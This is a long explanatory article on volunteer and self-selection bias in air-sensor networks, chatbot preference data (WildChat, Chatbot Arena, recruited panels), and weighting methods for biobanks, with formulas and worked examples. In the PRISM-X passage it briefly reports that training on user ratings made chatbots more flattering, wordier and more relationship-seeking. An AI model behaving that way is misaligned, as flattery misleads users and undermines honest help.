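Extra sensors in a well-covered area add little information. Yearly averages from older and newer outdoor sensors in the same tract had a correlation of 0.85, and in tracts with at least ten sensors, one sensor accounted for about 90% of the variation in another's daily readings. However, neighbouring readings may be less interchangeable near a strong source of pollution. Chung and Rohr found a correlation of only 0.23 between a sensor near an airport and an official monitor about 100 metres away, though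 a single pair of different instruments is weak evidence against the broader pattern.

Although cleaner areas have more sensors overall, Graff Zivin and colleagues found that people buy more when pollution in their own area rises, notably during wildfires. In Texas, Chung and Rohr found that sensors less than a year old averaged 12.7 micrograms, while those more than three years old averaged 6.4. They also report an average of 12.7 for rural sensors, so it is hard to tell whether age or location explains the gap. If people install sensors in response to smoke, a rise in the network's average could partly come from new sensors in smoky areas.

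### Correcting the readings and filling the gaps

*A model for rapid PM2.5 exposure estimates in wildfire conditions* uses these readings to estimate smoke exposure, but warns that nobody checks the sensors' quality and that some may be badly placed. Cassard and Jauvion (2020), in *High-Resolution Air Quality Prediction Using Low-Cost Sensors*, found that predictions from their company, Plume Labs, were more accurate in areas with more low-cost sensors. If the same holds for PurpleAir, California's richer and cleaner neighbourhoods will tend to get the most accurate information about their air.

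PurpleAir sensors also tend to overestimate fine particles, especially in humid air or smoke. Official monitors make it possible to correct this, because researchers can put a sensor beside one and compare the two. Chung and Rohr used a national correction derived from such comparisons:

corrected reading = 0.52 × raw reading − 0.085 × relative humidity + 5.71

The correction formula turns a raw reading of 40 micrograms at 50% humidity into 20.8 − 4.25 + 5.71, or about 22. Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026), in *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments*, found that a national correction worked better in Philadelphia than locally derived ones. The corrected readings were typically off by about 1.6 micrograms, and the overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out. Relatively few trustworthy monitors can therefore improve thousands of volunteered readings.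 The formula is less reliable in dust storms and very heavy smoke, and it can't supply a reading for a street without a sensor.

In *Investigating Use of Low-Cost Sensors to Increase Accuracy and Equity*, Considine (2022) used a simulation to test where additional sensors would help most. She treated detailed daily estimates of California's pollution in 2016 as the true values and kept the official monitors where they were. She then added between 50 and 1,000 simulated sensors at sites drawn from existing PurpleAir locations, schools, places near major roads, or polluted and disadvantaged areas. She assigned every square kilometre the reading from its nearest monitor or sensor and compared that reading with the true value.

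As the number of sensors grew, placing them at schools reduced the average error most for every demographic group in the study, provided the sensors were reasonably accurate. This probably worked because schools are spread out roughly as people are. Sensors in pollution hotspots could help the people living there but make a wider map less accurate. For example, a sensor beside a motorway may be the nearest one to people several streets away, where the air is much cleaner.

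## Donated chats and votes: what language models learn that people want

To learn what people want, chatbot developers rely on conversations that some users agreed to share and votes that some visitors chose to cast. They can easily mistake these donors' requests and tastes for everyone's, because they have no equivalent of the official monitor that can show when a home air sensor reads too high.

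### How chats and votes train a model

A developer fine-tunes a model on donated chats by giving it each request and adjusting it to make each token of the recorded answer more probable. In WildChat, the answers came from OpenAI's models, so the donors contributed only the requests. A model trained on these logs learns to imitate ChatGPT on the tasks that WildChat's users brought, with many examples of common tasks and few of rare ones.

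In OpenAssistant, another open dataset, volunteers wrote both the requests and the assistant's replies, and ranked competing replies. Who chose to volunteer could therefore affect the requests, the replies and the rankings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who built the dataset as unrepresentative and its text as mostly English and Spanish.

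Votes need more processing. Most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a score. If models A and B have scores a and b, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually scale these scores so that a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes.

Suppose 70% of people under 35 prefer A to B, but only 40% of older people do. If 80% of the voters are under 35, A wins 64% of the votes and leads by 100 points on the Elo scale. In a population where 30% of adults are under 35, A would win only 49%, and B would rank first.

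The same formula can train a chatbot if the scores belong to answers instead of models. A developer first trains a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and produces a score, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and minimises this quantity for each vote:

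loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])

Here x is the request, y₁ the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer with probability π, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to that of rejected ones.

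Neither method normally accounts for who voted. If 70% of voters prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score, and a chatbot trained hard enough will be blunt with nearly everyone, even if the voters are perfectly representative. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on this effect, called preference collapse.

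### What WildChat's users ask for

Hicke and Tomlinson sampled 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and compared them with WildChat's users. They defined light users as people active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users as people active on at least 26. An AI model sorted the conversations into 30 topics. The table gives the share of conversations on some of these topics.

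| Topic | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Home and cars | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
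| Food and drink | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Light Copilot users asked about travel nearly as often as they asked for creative writing. Light WildChat users had 36 creative writing conversations for every one about travel. A developer who relied on WildChat would conclude that people rarely need help with travel, cooking or home repairs.

A test built from such logs can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose model A handles 90% of programming and creative writing requests well and 76% of all others, while model B handles 80% of both kinds well. A scores 81% on the light WildChat users' mix of requests but 77% on the light Copilot users' mix, while B scores 80% on each.

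To summarise the differences, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each group's topic shares, P and Q, with the average of the two, M:

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sum runs over all topics. The result is 0 when two groups have identical shares, and it grows as they overlap less. For topics, WildChat's value was 0.28 against light Copilot users and 0.19 against heavy ones. For the purpose of the conversation, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the values were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat therefore most resembles Copilot's heaviest users, but it differs from them too. The published topic shares reproduce the topic values only after taking a square root, which some software does automatically, so the largest possible value is probably about 0.83. Creative writing accounts for about two-fifths of the divergence between the two groups of light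 users.

Several things besides self-selection could have widened the gap. Copilot was part of a search engine, and the share of conversations in which its users looked up simple facts fell from 62% to 49% over the six months. The Copilot data also came only from the English-language interface, while WildChat includes many languages. WildChat identifies people only by IP address, so one person who moves between home and a café can count as two light users. This makes it harder to separate light users from heavy ones but doesn't affect WildChat's overall mix of topics.

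Copilot is also an imperfect reference sample. People who never use a chatbot are missing from both datasets. The data are from 2024, and the mix of requests changed even within that year. Individual users hardly changed their habits, but newcomers used Copilot differently from people who had joined earlier. Early users' chats will therefore become a worse guide as more people start using chatbots.

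### When a few users fill the logs

Some people donate far more conversations than others. Fiction accounts for 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first full release, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that the share falls to 7.1% when each user contributes only one conversation. Among the people who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The 34% figure fairly describes the workload on WildChat's servers, but the 7.1% figure is a better guide to how many people want stories, although it covers only WildChat's users.

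Some of the heaviest use comes from software. In the largest WildChat release, Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations began with a block of text that appeared in at least 100 conversations. The most common block, an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for players of an online game, appeared about 200,000 times. Most of these appearances came after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left conversations after that month out of their main comparison.

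*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) covers 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian addresses. Self-expression, a category that includes greetings, role play and personal reflection, rose from 14% of conversations in December 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma, Gero and colleagues suggest that people broadened their use as they grew familiar with ChatGPT. But part of the apparent growth in personal use may come from a few programs sending repeated prompts, if some of that traffic came through Australian addresses. Greetings and small talk averaged barely more than one exchange per conversation, which is also what an automated chat character would produce.

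Ma and colleagues also compared WildChat with OpenAI's own worldwide figures. They classed 61.1% of the Australian conversations as work-related, against 37.3% in OpenAI's data, and concluded that Australians in the dataset were comparatively work-oriented. But their WildChat samples from Britain (40.9%), the United States (51.0%), Canada (53.0%) and China (83.8%) were also above the worldwide figure. All five countries could be above average, but WildChat's unusual users are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have shaped their results and that the two sources differ in period and method.

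### Open voting and its defenders

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote on answers from two anonymous models. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, argues that openness improves the votes because unpaid people vote out of interest and the site attracts experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire. About 70% of each month's requests are new, so a developer can't train a model to memorise the test.

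These are advantages over a fixed test or a bored paid rater. But genuine interest in comparing chatbots is unusual, and anonymous voting makes it hard to check who the experts are or how many took part. New requests prevent memorisation, but the same kind of people write them. Visitors then select themselves again by choosing whether to vote. When the leaderboard was two years old, LMArena reported just over 3 million votes from tens of millions of pairings, so most pairings led to no vote. People may be more likely to vote when one answer delights or annoys them.

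LMArena's voters influence models directly, because the site tests unreleased versions for developers and shares some of the data with them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private versions, and argued that publishing only the best score biases the ranking. LMArena replied that any developer may test several versions and that the benefit is small. By its calculation, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and the advantage fades as new votes come in.

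New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because a version suits the tastes of Arena's visitors, since later visitors will probably share those tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%, but Arena points out that this gain was measured on a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. We therefore don't know how large the gain would be among human voters.

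### What a recruited panel found

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models for a project called HUMAINE. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once.

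Their statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties:

chance that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The larger ν is, the more often people declare a tie. η is A's advantage over B for a particular person, combining the difference in the models' general scores with adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues then post-stratified with census data.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. All 28 models are from an earlier generation, so their order is of little use now, but the differences show how much a ranking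 can depend on the voters' ages.

Several models had nearly equal scores, so ranks can exaggerate small differences. Each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or five to seven for each pair of models, so some of the movement in rank is noise. But the ethnic and political groups were about as large, so noise should have moved their rankings by similar amounts. The greater effect of age is therefore probably real.

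The panel's conversations also differed from WildChat's. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9%, followed by sport, technology and cooking, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical assistance. This suggests that recruited people bring ordinary needs that are rare in the donated logs. It isn't a direct measure of WildChat's bias, because the two datasets' topics were classified differently and people may choose other topics when paid to chat.

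Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that recruited panels are better than open voting. Their data are public, so others can check the analysis. The panel is self-selected too, since people join Prolific to take part in online studies, and a census adjustment can't make its members over 55 resemble people of that age who would never join. The adjustment also leaves out education and income. Because the study compared groups within its own panel, it can't show how far Arena's ranking is from the one the public would produce.

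### When the answers are too alike

Even perfectly representative voters can reveal only preferences that distinguish the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants comfort that draws on their faith, and the other wants secular advice. If all the answers are secular, the religious person's vote might show that they prefer shorter answers, but it can't show that they wanted a religious one. Giving that vote more weight would only strengthen the preference for short answers.

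Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected answers that ranged from secular to traditional and from self-expressive to security-minded. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 leading language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive end and covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request, as a developer might when collecting votes, 60% to 80% of the sets had no traditional answer or no security-minded one.

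The researchers then tested whether a model could learn the missing values. They used requests from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and trained models to favour each value in turn. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, training barely worked, even with answers from 21 models. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The share of candidate sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

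An AI judge made the choices in these training tests and also scored the results. It agreed with human labels 78% to 86% of the time and always favoured a single value, whereas people are less consistent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that similar answers block learning, but weaker evidence about how well varied answers would work with human voters.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. Sixty-six percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and a subset of 2,215 participants is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten people compared the same answers, so a developer can see how their opinions divide. This is impossible when every voter writes a different request.

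### Training on different groups' feedback

A few experiments have measured how much a model changes when different people give the feedback it learns from. Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to requests about gender. All the groups rated answers from the same pool, so differences in what each group tends to ask couldn't affect the results. The researchers then trained seven models, using equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared.

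Models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more in emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on white participants' ratings improved emotional awareness 4.7 points more than training on Black participants' ratings, and training on women's ratings improved toxicity 3.4 points more than training on men's. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the answers less. A smaller improvement therefore doesn't mean that a group gave worse feedback.

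Members of the same group also often disagreed. The groups' toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority verdict from each set of ratings. Some of that gain may come from having more training data, since there were 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers. But a developer who recruits varied raters and then takes a majority vote discards much of what they contributed.

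In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on the people who had supplied the feedback. Two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard version of Meta's Llama. A second received a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's pooled ratings and a fourth to adapt to each person's own ratings.

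Participants preferred both of the trained chatbots to the other two, but the personal version was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. This could mean that most of what people want from a chatbot is the same. Or, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, PRISM's answers may have been too similar to reveal how people differ. PRISM also had a median of only 19 comparisons per person, which is little to learn from. About two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, so the test may have missed people whom the chatbots suited less well.

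Training on ratings also made the chatbots more flattering, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that they may do harm over time.

Developers sometimes use AI to stand in for people who are missing from their data. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o imitating each participant from that person's profile. The imitations ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual choices much less well than people's own earlier choices did. They also raised different topics and were far more alike than the real participants, so they would be a poor substitute for people with unusual needs.

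Training a model for a whole country may not help the groups within it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) fine-tuned models for German culture and scored how well their answers represented particular demographic groups in several countries. The scores improved in 42.5% of comparisons and worsened in 49.7%. Even within Germany, they improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Training for Mexican culture had similar results.

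### Should models learn from observed preferences at all?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should generally avoid training models to match observed human behaviour before release. They reason that developers learn from a self-selected sample, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce its errors. Training then builds these errors into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. The preferences developers are trying to match also change as people use chatbots.

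The evidence from WildChat and HUMAINE supports the first part of this argument. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Demographic characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so weighting people by age or ethnicity would not solve this problem.

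That result calls for some caution because the consistent raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better chatbot.

As an alternative, Rodemann and colleagues recommend principles that developers state in advance. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, though people often break this rule. Rodemann and colleagues also favour examining and correcting a model after training. Stating principles lets outsiders read and dispute them. But somebody has to choose them, and Ali and colleagues warn that fixed principles can impose the values of a small group. A developer also can't use a rule about consistent choices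 to learn whether people need more help with travel or with fiction.

The paper's own case study shows how hard it is to do without observed preferences. Rodemann and colleagues compared two ways of generating text from the same model. One method scored higher on similarity to human writing, by 87 to 83. The other scored higher, by 90 to 82, on a measure based on stated principles, which rewards coherence and penalises repetition. Human evaluators also favoured this second method, choosing it for coherence 66% of the time. The evidence for stated principles therefore comes from asking people which text they preferred. The case study also tests imitation of human writing, not learning from votes.

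Rodemann and colleagues accept that statistical methods can correct many of these errors if developers state their assumptions about the population. Their argument is strongest against developers who treat whatever votes they have as the public's wishes, and weaker against those who name a target population and measure who is missing from the data. It is most persuasive about flattery, because even a perfectly representative sample of users might vote for it, so a developer who wants to prevent flattery needs a rule that doesn't depend on votes.

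## Weighting: how it works, what it recovers and what it costs

A developer who has named a target population and measured who is missing from the data can try to correct the difference with inverse probability weighting. She first finds characteristics recorded for both the donors and a reference sample, and recodes the answers so that they mean the same thing in both. Next, she pools the records and fits a model that uses those characteristics to predict whether a record came from a donor. She turns the predictions into weights that give more influence to donors from groups that rarely donate. Finally, she checks the balance, meaning whether the weighted donors resemble the reference sample.

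In the home-care example, 1% of the 200,000 residents who need care donated their records, as did 4% of the other 800,000. Each donor's weight is one divided by their group's participation probability, which gives 100 for donors who need care and 25 for the rest. The 2,000 donors who need care then represent 200,000 people and the other 32,000 represent 800,000, so the weighted share who need care is 20%, the same as in the population.

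The council doesn't know the participation probabilities, but it can estimate them from a random survey of 10,000 residents, of whom about 2,000 will need care. In the pooled records, half of the 4,000 people who need care are donors, as are 80% of the 40,000 who don't. If p is the share of donors among pooled records of a given kind, then:

weight = (1 − p) / p

This gives 1 for donors who need care and 0.25 for the others. The survey covered one resident in 100, so multiplying both numbers by 100 gives the original weights of 100 and 25.

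The council can already answer its main question with a survey that measures need. Weighting is useful for everything else in the donated records, such as years of diagnoses and prescriptions that no survey could collect. If only need affects whether people donate, the council can use the same weights to estimate how many residents take medicine for dementia.

Weighting makes such estimates less precise, because a few people with large weights can have a large influence on the result. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, here in the sense of precision:

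effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000,000, and their squares add up to 2,000 × 100² + 32,000 × 25², or 40 million. Dividing 1,000,000² by 40 million gives 25,000, so the 34,000 weighted donors are about as informative as a random sample of 25,000. That loss is small compared with the gain in accuracy, since the unweighted estimate of need was no more accurate than one from eight residents picked at random.

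Weighted estimates vary more when some groups hardly donate at all. If only 20 people in a group of 20,000 donate, each has a weight of 1,000. Developers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

### When the weights leave out need

Reference samples often lack the characteristic that matters most. Suppose the council has only census figures on age. If only age affects donation, and 1% of people aged 80 and over donate compared with 4% of younger people, weighting by age raises the estimated share of people who need care from 14.7% to the correct 20%.

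Now suppose that need affects donation, so that in every age group 1% of people who need care donate and 4% of the others do.

| | Residents | Donors | Weight | Donors who need care | Residents who need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 and over | 200,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 20% | 50% |
| Under 80 | 800,000 | 29,000 | 27.6 | 3.4% | 12.5% |

Weighting by age now raises the estimate only from 5.9% to 6.8%. The balance check would look perfect because the weighted donors have exactly the right mix of ages. A balance check can't reveal the effect of a characteristic that the reference sample doesn't contain.

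### What weighting recovered in UK Biobank

van Alten and colleagues built their weights for UK Biobank by comparing 491,268 donors with the census records of 687,491 people of the invited ages and places. They used ten characteristics: year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing tenure, number of cars, self-reported health and living alone. Characteristics can combine in their effects, as when retirement makes a healthy person more likely to join but makes no difference to someone who is ill. Allowing for every pair of categories produced 4,820 candidate predictors. The researchers chose among them with LASSO, a method that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero.

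| | Census | Donors | Weighted donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Too ill or disabled to work | 6.9% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |

Volunteering distorted all 21 of the associations that van Alten and colleagues tested, and some had the wrong sign. Donors born before 1950 were about half a percentage point less likely than younger donors to report poor health, but in the census the older group was about five points more likely to report it. Other associations were too weak. Donors in poor health were 30 points less likely than other donors to have paid work, compared with 50 points in the census. A model trained on the unweighted data would therefore underestimate how often ill health and unemployment occur together.

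Van Alten and colleagues found that weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no traits, and 78% in associations between traits with several levels, such as years of education. These figures overstate how well weighting works, because the researchers tested the weights on the same characteristics they had used to build them. When they rebuilt the weights without the two traits in each association, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias.

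The 69% is a better guide to what weighting can do for traits that censuses don't record, but even that may be too high. Car ownership is closely related to employment and home ownership, so weights that leave it out can still partly correct for it. They may correct much less for a personality trait that makes people volunteer. Van Alten and colleagues advise new biobanks to collect characteristics that a census or population register also records, so that better weights can be made in future.

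The effective sample size fell to an average of 156,698 people, 32% of the original, and ranged from 118,370 to 202,999 depending on the association. That is still a very large sample for studying common conditions. For a rare disease with 300 cases among the donors, a similar reduction could leave too little data to learn from.

Earlier studies were more reassuring. According to van Alten and colleagues, Batty and colleagues compared how strongly various risk factors predicted death in UK Biobank and in representative health surveys, and concluded that volunteer bias mattered little. Stamatakis and colleagues weighted the donors to resemble 6,666 people in the Health Survey for England and found that such associations changed little. Most also changed little with the census weights, but the association between physical inactivity and death grew much stronger. People who did no physical activity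 died at 2.03 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week, up from 1.34 times before weighting.

Van Alten and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier studies' data, since only 68% of the people selected for the health surveys took part and the surveys lack detailed locations. The choice of outcome probably matters too. Poor health and unemployment can both affect whether someone travels to an assessment centre, but an illness that causes death ten years later can affect whether someone joins only if it is already present. The earlier studies may therefore be right about most causes of death and still be a poor guide to associations between health and work.

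### Why ordinary controls are not enough

Researchers often handle a troublesome characteristic by controlling for it, which means comparing people who are alike in it. Van Alten and colleagues warn that controlling can't replace weighting when joining depends on both traits under study.

In the earlier example of health and education, 33% of the more educated donors and 20% of the less educated were in poor health, although the true share was half in both groups. Controlling for education means looking within each group, which leaves those shares unchanged. Controlling for health as well would leave nothing to compare. Weighting works because it restores the correct number of each kind of person. The participation probabilities were 8% for people with neither disadvantage, 4% for those with one and 1% for those with both, so the weights are 12.5, 25 and 100. Each of the four groups then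 represents 250,000 people again, and the false association between health and education disappears.

Controlling for people's characteristics is enough if donation depends only on those characteristics and not on the outcome, as when age alone determines who donates. That is rarely a safe assumption for a study of health in a biobank where health affects who joins.

### Two reweighted genetic studies

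Two teams have weighted UK Biobank's genetic data, with partly conflicting results. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler and colleagues used the Health Survey for England as their reference sample and matched 14 variables, including some the census doesn't record, such as body weight, smoking and drinking. Van Alten's team used its census weights in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*. Both teams looked for gene variants associated with particular traits and estimated heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that the measured variants explain.

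Schoeler and colleagues examined 1,690 associations across 19 traits. Weighting weakened a quarter of them by at least 20% and strengthened 17% by at least that much, but reversed none. Heritability estimates clearly changed for five traits, falling for four. In van Alten's study, weighting mostly increased the estimated effects of known genetic variants, by 18% for alcohol consumption, 11% for education and 2% for height, but reduced them by 16% for breast cancer. It also raised heritability estimates for most traits.

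Van Alten's team attributes the disagreement to its larger reference sample and its use of region, which strongly predicts who joined. But the larger sample may not have given the better answer for body mass index. Weighting lowered the heritability of this trait from 24% to 19% in Schoeler's study and hardly changed it in van Alten's, but Schoeler's team had matched donors to the population on body mass index itself, which was impossible with the census. Both teams matched on education, and both found that its heritability rose by about three percentage points.

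The studies also consistently show that weighting matters more for traits tied to behaviour and social position than for bodily measurements such as height or blood pressure. A developer who uses UK Biobank to predict drinking or loneliness therefore has more reason to weight the data than one who predicts cholesterol.

Weighting severely reduced precision in van Alten's study. The effective sample size fell by 62% on average, and the number of variants clearly linked to body mass index dropped from 1,205 to 127. Some of the lost links may have been false, but others probably disappeared only because the estimates became less precise. Weighting also revealed four links that the ordinary analysis had missed, three for type 1 diabetes and one for breast cancer. No other dataset had shown these links, so the researchers advise against biological follow-up for now.

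One way to check the weights is to see how much they shrink the false genetic association with sex described earlier. Van Alten's weights reduced the apparent heritability of sex only from 1.13% to 0.95%, a smaller drop than Schoeler's weights produced. Van Alten's team takes the remaining 0.95% as a sign that some volunteer bias remains, though faulty laboratory probes may account for part of that figure.

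### Biobanks with sicker volunteers

Volunteers are not always healthier than other people. ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), recruits from the university's existing patients. In *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared ATLAS's 104,516 donors with more than 1.4 million UCLA patients who had not joined. Donors averaged 12.8 visits a year, and the other patients averaged 6.7. Seventy percent of donors had their regular doctor at UCLA, compared with 22% of the others. Weights designed to correct for unusually healthy volunteers would increase the skew in these data.

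Only about 7% of patients joined, but 64% of those who received an offer accepted it. Who got an offer may therefore have skewed the sample more than who accepted. Because the hospital has records of all its patients, Pimplaskar and colleagues could correct for both without an outside survey. They based their weights on age, number of visits, whether the patient had a regular doctor at UCLA, and two measures of neighbourhood disadvantage. The target population was UCLA's patients, so the weights don't make the donors resemble Los Angeles as a whole.

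The researchers then tested 1,879 associations between gene variants and diseases established by earlier studies. They report that weighting replicated 54% more known variants, but this figure compares the 17.8% of associations that appeared only with weighting to the 11.5% that appeared only without it. Another 20.7% appeared in both analyses. Including those, weighting raised the share replicated from 32.2% to 38.5%, an improvement of about a fifth. Even this smaller gain is surprising, because weighting had cut the effective sample size from 48,664 to 11,320.

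The weighted analysis also produced 114 significant associations in the opposite direction to the established ones, up from three. Pimplaskar and colleagues point to ancestry as one cause, because weighting gave more influence to patients of non-European ancestry and most of the established associations came from studies of Europeans. More results would also appear significant in both directions if the estimates were less precise than reported. Until researchers repeat the work at another hospital, the study is stronger evidence that weighting changes genetic findings than that it improves them.

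All of Us, the American research programme, deliberately recruits groups that medical research has neglected. Its participants are older and more educated than American adults overall but report worse health. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Kambara, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) weights participants by matching ten characteristics with a national health survey of 16,639 people, then post-stratifies the weights to national totals for age, sex, race and ethnicity.

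Kambara and colleagues compared the associations between these characteristics in All of Us with those in the national survey. The All of Us associations accounted for 74% of the variation in the national ones before weighting and 96% after. This test again used the characteristics that had gone into the weights. The national survey also relies on volunteers, since only 51% of the people selected in its first period gave an interview, and 35% in its second. Its organisers adjust for this, but only using characteristics they know about. A quarter of All of Us participants also have no weight, mostly because they left a question unanswered.

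### RAILS and a test on new questions

In *RAILS*, Chen, Guide and colleagues (2025) developed a different set of weights for All of Us and tested them on questions not used to build them. They first estimated a weight for each participant from a national interview survey of 24,678 people. They then adjusted the weights by raking, which matches one set of known totals at a time. If men account for 40% of the total weight but 49% of adults, raking multiplies every man's weight by 49/40 and every woman's by 51/60. It then does the same for age, income and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

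Matching single characteristics may not be enough, because a dataset can have the right numbers of renters and older people but too few older renters. But there may be no set of weights that matches every combination. RAILS therefore adds combinations one by one, starting with those that best predict participation. If raking then fails, it drops the latest addition and tries again. In simulations where combinations mattered, estimates of how common a condition was were off by 14% to 15% of the true rate with raking on single characteristics, and by about 3% with RAILS. In simpler simulations, raking on single characteristics did just as well.

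For the real data, Chen and colleagues weighted 213,520 participants to match national figures exactly in every category of age, sex, race, region, income, education and housing. They then compared the participants' answers to three other questions with those in the national interview survey. The last column of the table covers all possible answers to each question, and the other columns show only one of them.

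| | National survey | All of Us, unweighted | All of Us, weighted | Change in total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually goes to a doctor's office for care | 88.0% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 45% smaller |
| Rates own health as excellent | 24.3% | 11.1% | 11.9% | 28% smaller |
| Has no health insurance | 11.1% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 24% larger |

Weighting made the insurance figure worse. Chen and colleagues note that people's insurance changes often and that the two sources collected answers at different times and in different ways. The weights may also be responsible. Household income was $35,000 or less for 41% of participants but 18% of American adults, so weighting reduces the influence of people on low incomes, who are generally more likely to be uninsured. If uninsured people at every income level rarely join, correcting for income will move the estimate further from the truth. Kambara and colleagues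 included insurance among their ten characteristics, so their weights are better for studying who lacks it.

A model trained to find people without access to care could learn this error even though the weighted data matched the country exactly on seven characteristics. The safest check is to compare the weighted donors with the population on a measure that the developer left out of the weights and that is closely related to the need in question.

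### Weighted training and neural networks

Developers can also use weights when training a model. Training normally minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Weighted training multiplies each donor's loss, ℓ, by that donor's weight, w, before taking the average:

weighted loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / n

If the weights are correct and average 1, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population. Machine-learning researchers call the method importance weighting.

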